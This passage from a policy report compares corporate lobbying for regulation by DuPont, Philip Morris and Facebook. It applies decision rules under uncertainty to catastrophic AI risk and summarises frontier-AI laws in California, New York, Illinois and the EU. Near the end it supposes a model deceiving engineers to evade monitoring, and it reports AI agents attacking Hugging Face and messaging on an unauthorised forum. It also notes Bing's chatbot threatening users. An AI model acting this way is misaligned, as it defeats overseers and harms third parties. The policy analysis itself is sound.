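DuPont resisted regulation for more than a decade before asking for it. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the upper-atmosphere ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, but it asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence. Its spokesmen said CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs.

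*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains how DuPont's interests changed. Consumers turned against CFC aerosols in the 1970s, and the US government then restricted them. This left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than ten years. DuPont's scientists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were available, so the company stopped funding the work.

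In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont announced its support for international limits in September 1986. Without them, it expected the United States to impose strict rules of its own. It also expected to sell the replacements for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Executives had realised that limits on supply would raise prices and profits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*.

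Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but saw no need to go further. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, quotes the company's statement that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

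DuPont said it acted voluntarily on the scientific consensus. Maxwell and Briscoe think its managers had chosen the replacements in 1986, and that the panel's report only made them move faster. Both accounts can be true, because DuPont needed the science to persuade governments to create a market for its new products.

The treaty worked. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and according to a case study from the business school INSEAD (2026), DuPont's decision eventually contributed to the healing of the ozone layer. DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying DuPont's replacement, and Congress accepted the company's help but went further than it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and limited some of the replacements, which also damaged ozone, though less.

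### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

By the time Philip Morris asked for regulation, it was widely known that cigarettes killed people. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 2006 a federal judge found that Philip Morris and other cigarette companies had broken racketeering law through decades of deception.

Philip Morris had fought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all the way to the Supreme Court. In February 2000, weeks before it won, it decided to seek FDA regulation instead. According to *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2014), it wanted the law to override injury claims under state law in return, and its chief lobbyist told congressional staff that the company would do everything it could to kill any bill that failed to do so. The company also criticised two early bills in public while rallying support for them in private,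 so that nobody would think it was dictating terms to Congress.

Internal documents suggest another motive. In 1996 Philip Morris began Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation and keep its political influence, according to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009). The company also had a market to protect, with 50.4 per cent of American cigarette sales at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. Smaller competitors such as Reynolds American, which makes Camel, feared that the law would freeze their market shares, and some called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to Oneindia (2007).

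The Act's text gave them reason for this fear. Products on sale by 15 February 2007 could stay on sale without review, but makers of newer products had to file an expensive application. Berman writes in *The Faltering Promise of FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2018) that this favoured the companies that already dominated the market. The Act also prohibited the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, and it exempted menthol from a ban on flavours. But it gave the FDA power to set standards for tobacco products and let states restrict cigarette marketing. It also left injury claims under state law unchanged, so Philip Morris did not get everything it had demanded.

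Nearly ten years later, Berman could find no perceptible effect on smoking, which had kept falling slightly each year, as before. The FDA's scientific advisers had estimated in 2011 that banning menthol cigarettes would save more than 300,000 lives by 2050. The Biden administration proposed a ban in 2022 but never finished it, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025, according to *Into the Ashtray* (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, 2025). Health groups that had sued to force the FDA to act dropped their suit that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Tobacco Groups Drop Suit Over FDA Delay in Banning Menthol* (2025). A former FDA official wrote in FDLI's *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?* that the agency had not put into effect a single rule that would greatly reduce the harm from tobacco.

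Philip Morris's compromises explain only part of this failure. Congress gave the FDA the power to ban menthol, and administrations of both parties failed to use it. Courts struck down graphic warnings and limits on colourful advertising after lawsuits from other tobacco companies, including R.J. Reynolds. The law's effect on competition is unclear. A Citigroup analyst predicted that it would raise profits by driving up costs for small discount manufacturers, according to the Partnership to End Addiction. Two companies now control about 90 per cent of the American cigarette market, but they reached that share partly through mergers.

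An earlier tobacco law, passed in 1965, is a closer comparison with AI. It required health warnings on cigarette packets and, in exchange, prevented states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. Glantz and colleagues argue that the companies won in the long run, because the bargain stopped local efforts for decades and the warnings helped the companies defend themselves in court. Anthropic's October 2026 draft would similarly have overridden some state AI rules in return for a federal law. A legislator considering such a trade should compare what the federal law would do in practice with what the states could do without it.

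### Facebook's requests for regulation

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg asked governments to regulate four things: harmful content, election integrity, privacy, and the ability to move data between services. He agreed with lawmakers that his company had too much power over speech in *The internet needs new rules. Let's start in these four areas* (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Meyer (2019) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* that such a request would have seemed absurd a year earlier. During that year, the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and the EU's data-protection law took effect.

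Some of Zuckerberg's requests would have burdened Facebook very little. He wanted every major internet service to publish quarterly figures on harmful content, and Facebook already published similar reports. He also wanted one global privacy framework instead of rules that varied by country and state, which would have made compliance easier for a company operating almost everywhere. But he also invited penalties for companies that made mistakes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, saw "fundamental problems" in letting governments police harmful content, according to Gross (2019), in *The Week in Internet News*.

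Outsiders knew much more about Facebook's privacy failures than about its effects on children. The Federal Trade Commission investigated the privacy failures and fined the company $5 billion in July 2019. The public learned about much of the company's research on teenagers only in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal. In his article, Zuckerberg had not asked for rules on how the design of his products affected children.

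Congress passed no general privacy law in the five years after Zuckerberg's request. In 2022, the European Union passed the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess the risks they create and submit to outside audits, and the Digital Markets Act, which gives users a right to move their data. EU officials had their own reasons for passing both laws, so Zuckerberg deserves little credit or blame for them.

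Facebook, now called Meta, also tried to govern itself, for example by setting up an independent board to hear appeals against its decisions to remove posts. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argues that these measures, which began around 2018, seemed intended to head off government scrutiny. Nearly a decade later, she writes, jury trials revealed that Meta had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers. She sees the same danger in letting AI companies police themselves.

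According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company showed that tobacco companies promoted voluntary marketing codes to prevent binding rules, even though they knew the codes did not work. Nobody has published a comparable document from an AI company, but Meta's record is a good reason not to accept the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 as a substitute for law.

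Khan is less fair to Amodei. She describes him as proposing that the companies police themselves, but in June he had asked for a regulator that could block dangerous models. She wants legislators to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision too, along with breaking up the largest companies. She also wants officials to enforce existing liability and consumer-protection law immediately.

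She cites railways and nuclear energy to show that American government can manage dangerous technologies, but both examples are awkward for her case. Nuclear companies got a limit on their liability, while she wants AI companies to face liability. According to the historian Gabriel Kolko, railway executives supported federal regulation for years before Congress created a commission to oversee them in 1887. Barker uses Kolko's work as an early example of regulatory capture.

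### Did private gain lead to bad law?

DuPont and Philip Morris both expected to profit from regulation, but the ozone treaty worked and the tobacco law has so far disappointed the people who hoped it would cut smoking. The most likely reason is that DuPont could make more money by selling something less harmful, while Philip Morris made its money from cigarettes and would have been hurt by any rule that sharply reduced smoking. Asking whether a company would still profit if a law achieved its goal is therefore more useful than asking whether it would profit from the law.

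AI companies fit neither pattern well. Anthropic earns its money from the kind of system it warns about, and nobody has yet built a replacement that is known to be safe. If a law made customers pay more for models that had passed demanding tests, a company good at passing them would have a motive like DuPont's. But a company good only at influencing the tests would profit just as much. Unlike cigarettes, AI has large benefits, so a law could succeed without shrinking the industry.

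Scientific evidence from outside an industry did not reliably produce good law either. The evidence against tobacco was the strongest in any of these cases, but the law that followed was weak. The guidelines on recombinant DNA turned out well even though the evidence of danger mostly did not hold up. In the successful cases, officials could change the rules quickly when the evidence changed. Governments tightened the ozone treaty within three years, and the NIH loosened its guidelines within a few. By contrast, the FDA needs White House support for most new tobacco rules, and the companies can then challenge them in court.

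The choice of regulator matters for the same reason. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran a cryptocurrency exchange, asked Congress to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The Los Angeles Times points out that this agency was underfunded and overworked, while the alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was well funded and sceptical of cryptocurrency. The FDA's commissioner warned in 2007 that his agency had no expertise in ordinary tobacco products.

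Five well-known cases can't establish a rule. Another writer could choose five others and reach a different conclusion, and nobody knows what tobacco law Congress would have passed if Philip Morris had kept fighting regulation.

Recombinant DNA is the case most like AI. Its dangers were hypothetical, and in 1975 the technique was only a few years old and progressing quickly, as Katja Grace notes in her study of Asilomar. But biologists had no products to withdraw, and the NIH had years to test their fears. The ozone case took even longer, with 14 years between Molina and Rowland's paper and DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs. AI companies release new models within months, so if legislators waited 14 years for comparable evidence, it would be about models the companies had replaced long before.

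## How should law treat a catastrophe whose probability nobody can measure?

Legislators who cannot wait 14 years for evidence must decide how much to spend to prevent an event without knowing how likely it is. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put probabilities on the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can name the outcomes but not their probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

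He also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare, because officials can often give a probability range, such as 1 to 5 per cent. But *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for frontier AI, nobody can even list all the relevant events, because people have not yet imagined many of them.

### Working backwards from the cost

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies a loss by its probability. A legislature that lacks the probability can work backwards and ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be for a rule to pay for itself. The rule is worth its cost when

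*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Here *p* is the yearly probability of the catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk the rule removes, *L* is the loss and *C* is the rule's yearly cost. As an illustration, suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year and removes 10 per cent of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The rule breaks even if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is 1 per cent. If the rule removes only 1 per cent of the risk, the break-even probability is 10 per cent a year.

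In the first case, legislators don't need to agree on whether *p* is 2 or 5 per cent, because the rule passes either way. But they need to know what period a forecast covers. Amodei's figure of a 25 per cent chance of disaster works out to about 2.8 per cent a year if it covers the next decade, but 0.4 per cent a year if it covers the next 75 years.

The formula's main weakness is that *r* may be as hard to estimate as *p*. Nobody has measured how much of the risk of losing control a testing law would remove, and a tenfold error in *r* changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in *p*. Sunstein adds that the method fails when both costs and benefits could be anywhere from zero to enormous.

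Lawmakers could treat every outcome as equally likely, but the probability they assign to catastrophe would then depend on how they list the outcomes. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 50 per cent. Splitting catastrophe into cyberattack, biological weapon and loss of control raises its total to 75 per cent, although nothing in the world has changed.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, reply that people reveal a probability whenever they act. A legislature that rejects the $10 billion rule in the first example behaves as if *p* were below 1 per cent. But an implied probability need not have any evidence behind it. Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities, but points out that this is also true of the choices his two Labradors make, for instance about cars and strange noises.

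### Precaution, weak and strong

Under the weak precautionary principle, a lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment applies this principle to threats of serious or irreversible damage and supports "cost-effective measures". Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) calls the weak version sensible. But it decides very little, because supporters of a reporting duty and of a permanent ban will both call their measure cost-effective.

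Under the strong precautionary principle, anyone who wants to do something potentially dangerous has the burden of proving that it is safe before they begin. Altman came close to endorsing this principle when he told the UN that developers need a strong case for human control before they train a system. Sunstein objects that inaction has dangers too, so the principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself.

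Precautions can cause harm of their own. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's phase-out of nuclear power led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because power stations burned more fossil fuel. A halt to frontier AI could delay medicines that would have saved lives. Enforcing a halt worldwide could also be dangerous. According to an article in New Humanist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping, has suggested that the United States consider air strikes on rogue data centres if international regulation fails. A strike on a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent.

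Defenders of precaution answer that the dangers of acting and of not acting are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of offshore oil, where saving energy would avoid some drilling at, in the group's view, no appreciable risk. A duty to report serious AI incidents is similar, since it costs money but is very unlikely to kill anyone.

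This argument is harder to make for a treaty that halts development. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the consequences of the two possible mistakes. If governments wrongly continue, humanity dies out. If they wrongly halt, they may give up economic, scientific and medical benefits and fall behind countries that cheat. Halting could also lead to a war over enforcing the treaty, so the choice is harder than this comparison suggests.

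*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives a formal condition for precaution when one option is well understood and the other may bring surprises. The safe option is better if its advantage in unforeseen cases, multiplied by the weight those cases deserve, exceeds the risky option's advantage in foreseeable cases. The argument for precaution is therefore strongest when most surprises are unpleasant. That is a fair assumption about an untested chemical in drinking water, but AI could also bring pleasant surprises, such as an unexpected cure.

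### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends extra precautions against worst cases for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from an enormous loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits long after they have left office. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the worst case. In 2024 Sunstein applied the idea to AI, among other dangers. When the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if society ends up taking too many.

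That understates the consequences of being wrong. Sunstein himself describes a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to prevent. It could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left to address a hazard that is terrible but not catastrophic and has a 90 per cent chance of happening.

Fear has also produced bad law. New Humanist opens with Franklin Roosevelt's line about having nothing to fear but fear itself, but in February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed an emergency order authorising the army to remove people from military zones. The army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes. Congress made disobedience a crime and did not apologise until 1988.

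Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later relied on it to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. An expiry date eventually helped, because Congress ended the bulk collection the following year when the relevant section came up for renewal.

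Rules for a handful of AI companies threaten civil liberties far less than either of these laws. Monitoring everyone's use of computing power would threaten them more. New Humanist asks for rules that are limited in scope, open to challenge and easy to reverse. Those are reasonable conditions for any law that legislators pass in a hurry.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein recounts an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner with two choices. The first choice brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second.

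John Rawls, whose work Gardiner builds on, thought maximin made sense under three conditions: nobody has reliable probabilities, the rejected option has outcomes one can hardly accept, and the chooser cares little about the gains he gives up. AI arguably meets the first two, but a choice between developing it and permanently banning it fails the third, because the possible gains in health and wealth are very large. A delay of two or three months comes much closer to meeting all three, because it postpones most of those gains instead of giving them up.

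Sunstein rejects the common criticism that maximin requires unlimited fear of risk, because it assumes that the chooser knows the probabilities. A better objection is that maximin ignores how much the options differ. Suppose one policy scores 10 if things go well and −5 if they go badly, and another scores 15 or −6. Maximin picks the first policy because its worst result is better, even though the second could score 5 points more and risks losing only 1 point more. A related rule, minimax regret, measures how far each result falls short of the best that any policy could have achieved in the same circumstances, and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 5 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so minimax regret picks the second.

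Maximin may also rank halting and continuing AI development equally, because if one country halts and a less careful country continues, the worst case is still extinction.

### Keeping options open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when harm is irreversible and officials don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. Investors do something similar when they buy an option, which gives them the right, but not the obligation, to trade later.

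Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wants to publish a model that anyone can download and that it can never take back. There is an 80 per cent chance that the model is safe and brings a benefit of 100, and a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous and does 300 worth of harm. Publishing now is worth 20 on average. If the company instead waits a year, runs a test that reveals whether the model is safe, and publishes only if it is, the delay cuts the benefit of a safe model to 90, but waiting is worth 72 on average. If nobody learns anything during the year, publishing afterwards is worth only 12, so waiting is better than publishing now only if people learn something in the meantime.

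Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines this problem for proposals to slow down AI. His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. Without a slowdown, it takes 18 months for AI to outperform top experts at almost everything. People have a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI along the way. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling without delaying progress by more than 12 months, so that a rival does not overtake.

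Safety research would have to halve the final model's risk almost six times to meet the ceiling. At the assumed rate, this would take about 17 months even if the company devoted all its computing power to it. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. One policy that keeps both cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. These figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. They are useful mainly for showing how heavily the case for delay depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

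Gan also shows how a slower pace can increase the danger. A model in use poses some risk every month, so spreading the same progress over more months raises the total risk unless people use the time to make models safer. At a risk of 1 per cent a month, another year carries about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the institute LawAI apply the idea of options to government in an approach they call "radical optionality". According to LawAI's summary (2026), they want governments to build institutions, sources of information and legal powers now, because these take years to create, while avoiding overregulation in the short term. LawAI has also published a proposal for laws that take effect only once AI makes them cheap to obey. In its example, an official would have to certify that an automated tool can check a model for $10,000 or less, with error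 rates no higher than 1 per cent. The proposal acknowledges that an official who dislikes regulation could refuse ever to certify the tool. Dangerous models might also be developed before compliance becomes cheap.

The strongest objection to keeping options open is that waiting can cause irreversible losses too. Someone may die before a medicine arrives, and a country that loses a technological lead may never regain it. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes, but he separates two narrower meanings, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. Extinction is irreversible in both senses. Most losses from a short delay are not, but a long halt could cause some that are.

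### When the loss has no limit

Company leaders sometimes describe the possible loss as the whole future of humanity. If a legislature treats that loss as infinitely bad, *L* in the formula is infinite, and so is *p* × *r* × *L* for any probability above zero. A company then has to show only that catastrophe is possible, not that it is likely. In the earlier example, a warning from leaders who often warn without cause raised a legislator's estimate from 5 per cent to about 7. With infinite stakes, the original 5 per cent would justify any rule even without the warning, including a licence that only the company issuing the warning could obtain.

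Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. He can keep increasing the reward until your expected gain exceeds what is in the wallet, however little you believe him.

Opponents of regulation can also appeal to infinite stakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must sooner or later pass through superintelligence. If that future is infinitely valuable, a ban also risks an infinite loss, and the formula no longer gives an answer.

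A legislature could cap the loss it counts. If it values each of the 8 billion people alive at $10 million, roughly in line with the values American agencies use for preventing a death, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A finite figure makes the arithmetic possible but offers little protection from a mugger, because the $10 billion rule that removes 10 per cent of the risk would now break even at a yearly probability of about one in 800,000. The cap also leaves out future generations, which people who worry about extinction often consider the greatest part of the loss. A cap on what the country will spend on a danger nobody has demonstrated would do more to restrain an interested party.

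Another answer is to require a causal account. Gardiner would apply maximin only to "credible threats", and the law could make a company set out each step between its model and the catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of acquiring the necessary abilities. If it does, it has a 10 per cent chance of pursuing harmful goals, and if it pursues them, people have a 10 per cent chance of failing to stop it. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.2 per cent, and outsiders can look for evidence on each step. But a long, detailed story can sound more convincing than a short one, even though each extra step makes it less likely. The requirement also excludes dangers nobody has thought of, which *Dark Speculation* considers a central problem with AI. One of the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face wrote that it had surprised them.

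The best approach is probably to require more evidence for more burdensome measures. A company's word could be enough to require incident reports or admit inspectors, while a long halt would need evidence from people with nothing to gain. A company could then not expect a burdensome law based only on its own estimates of a disaster's size and probability. By this standard, the warnings about cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents already support fairly burdensome measures, because outsiders have checked some of the events behind them. A legislature that adopts this standard also has to give outsiders a way to obtain evidence, since companies control much of it.

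### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what it will do. By the time they know, it has become so established that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

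Transparency laws fit that advice. Amodei writes that Anthropic and other safety advocates supported measures to "preserve optionality" while the dangers were unclear. By June 2026 he thought that even governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. By then, the regulation he had called premature had also become harder to pass, which is the other half of the dilemma. The companies had far more customers and money and bigger lobbying budgets than in 2023, and Anthropic would soon have public shareholders.

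He says powerful AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he still advises against preparing detailed rules for the worst dangers. A legislature could reasonably follow that advice and still decide now which official would have emergency powers and how a court would review those powers.

### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in 2024 that governments should require a high standard of evidence about the risks before adopting "highly committal policy". Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes departing from existing regulation until people understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton consider estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI meaningless, because there are no past data to check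 them against. California's governor also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

Lawmakers have good reasons to want evidence before they write rules. A bad rule can do harm for decades, as American tobacco law did after Congress stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. Early rules may also miss the real danger, as Amodei once feared.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that waiting for evidence can stop it from appearing. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. A run of successes can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, after engineers neglected warnings partly because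 its first nine missions had succeeded.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what companies may build from rules about process, and want governments to begin with process rules that help people identify and study the risks. They list 15 goals for such rules. They also complain that five of Bommasani's co-authors, one of them a vice president at Meta, had not disclosed ties to companies. The undisclosed ties are a reason to check Bommasani's argument carefully, but they don't refute it. Krueger, one of Casper's co-authors, also has strong views and has called for an indefinite moratorium.

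Some writers compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. The comparison is only partly fair. By 1965 the Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas the case that AI could cause human extinction still rests mostly on argument. Someone who asks for more evidence about extinction may be right that there is little.

Both camps could accept a law that makes companies report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard to policies that commit a government heavily, and they also call for incident reporting and a registry, though they don't say what a regulator's role would be. The camps would still disagree about a law that lets the state block a model based on a plausible forecast.

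### What each rule supports

The table applies the decision rules to three measures, again with invented numbers. Reporting duties and access for outsiders cost $100 million a year and remove 1 per cent of the risk. Testing, with the power to block models, costs $10 billion and removes 10 per cent. A halt to frontier development costs $500 billion and removes half. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion, the measures break even when its yearly probability is 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent respectively.

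| Decision rule | Low: 0.2% a year | Middling: 2% a year | High: 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit break-even | Reporting | Reporting and testing | All three, if a halt adds enough to justify its extra cost |
| Weak precaution | Reporting, without waiting for proof | Testing too, without waiting for proof | A halt becomes possible |
| Strong precaution | A halt until developers prove safety | The same | The same |
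| Catastrophic-harm principle | Reporting, and testing if its cost is tolerable | Testing, with preparations for a halt | A halt, unless it carries comparable dangers |
| Maximin | A halt if it removes the worst case and gives up little; otherwise cheaper measures | The same | The same |
| Option value | Reporting, and legal powers for later use | Testing, and short delays that produce knowledge | A halt before irreversible steps, if the time produces knowledge |

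A legislature that knows only that the probability is between 0.2 and 20 per cent can justify reporting duties by the break-even test. To justify mandatory testing the same way, it needs some reason to think the probability is above 1 per cent.

The size of the loss matters just as much. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, testing breaks even at an annual probability of 0.1 per cent and a halt at 1 per cent. Two legislators can therefore agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still want very different laws if one is thinking of an attack on the banks and the other of human extinction.

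## Which laws on catastrophic AI risk are in force, and what do they owe to the companies?

Most of the law on catastrophic AI risk so far consists of reporting duties, which are the easiest measure to justify when nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 begins in stages from the same day. All three are transparency laws, so none lets officials stop a model. The European Union's AI Act goes further, with extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission can take such a model off the market.

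### What the four laws require

The full texts of the state laws are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For the EU, Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains the computing threshold, and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) describes the fines.

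| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California | Providers of models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whatever their revenue |
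| Harm the law addresses | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The same | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |
| What companies must do | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries for new models; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | The same, and register with the state | The same, and register and hire an auditor every year | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, notify the Commission |
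| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | Private auditors; emergency management agency; attorney general | The Commission's AI Office |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
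| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |

All three states also require a frontier developer with lower revenue to publish basic facts about each new model and to report serious incidents.

The states count only harm that a model causes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A company has to assess and write about foreseeable risks of that size. Anthropic's October 2026 draft for Congress used almost the same figures to limit when a court could suspend a model.

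The EU's definition has no minimum number of deaths. A model has systemic risk if its "high-impact capabilities" could harm society at scale, a definition that *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* describes as circular at first glance. In practice, whether a model qualifies depends heavily on the computing threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same threshold that Sacks attacked in Anthropic's draft. A provider above it can try to persuade the Commission that its model is safe, and the Commission can change the threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, the computing to train a model costs about $14 million at the EU's threshold and $140 million at the states'.

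### How SB 53 works, from safety plan to penalty

A California developer with $2 billion in annual revenue must first publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses its own standards. For example, it might promise extra safeguards for any model that, in at least 10 of 100 trials, gives novices useful help with making a pathogen.

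When the company releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It can do this on the day of release and doesn't need anyone's approval. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it also sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. In New York, the state has to agree to any schedule other than every three months.

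Now suppose the company's engineers discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The company has 15 days from the discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The office can pass the report to other agencies, but the public can't obtain it under California's public records law.

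An employee then tells the attorney general that the model had helped novices in 14 of 100 trials and that the company released it without the promised safeguards. The company violated the law by not following its own framework, so the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, or 0.05 per cent of the company's revenue. If adding the safeguards would have caused a delay that cost 1 per cent of revenue, or $20 million, the company saved $19 million by breaking its promise, even after paying the maximum penalty. It may still lose customers, and the episode could hurt it in other lawsuits.

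The company could also have lawfully avoided its original standard by changing it from 10 trials to 20 before the release. SB 53 requires a company to publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days, but no official decides whether the reasons are good. SB 53 also does not stop a company from withdrawing a safety promise, and it was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026.

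California can't set the standard itself, order a test, delay a release or recall a model. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its agents on 20 July 2026. If the attack was reportable, California's deadline was 4 August, and a 72-hour rule would have made it 23 July. But nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so the attack may be reportable only under the clause on models that deceive their developer. The agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised forum, but lawyers could dispute whether this was deception and whether it materially raised the risk of catastrophe. California should lower its threshold if its law doesn't clearly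 cover the best-documented failure of the year.

### SB 53 and the companies' own practices

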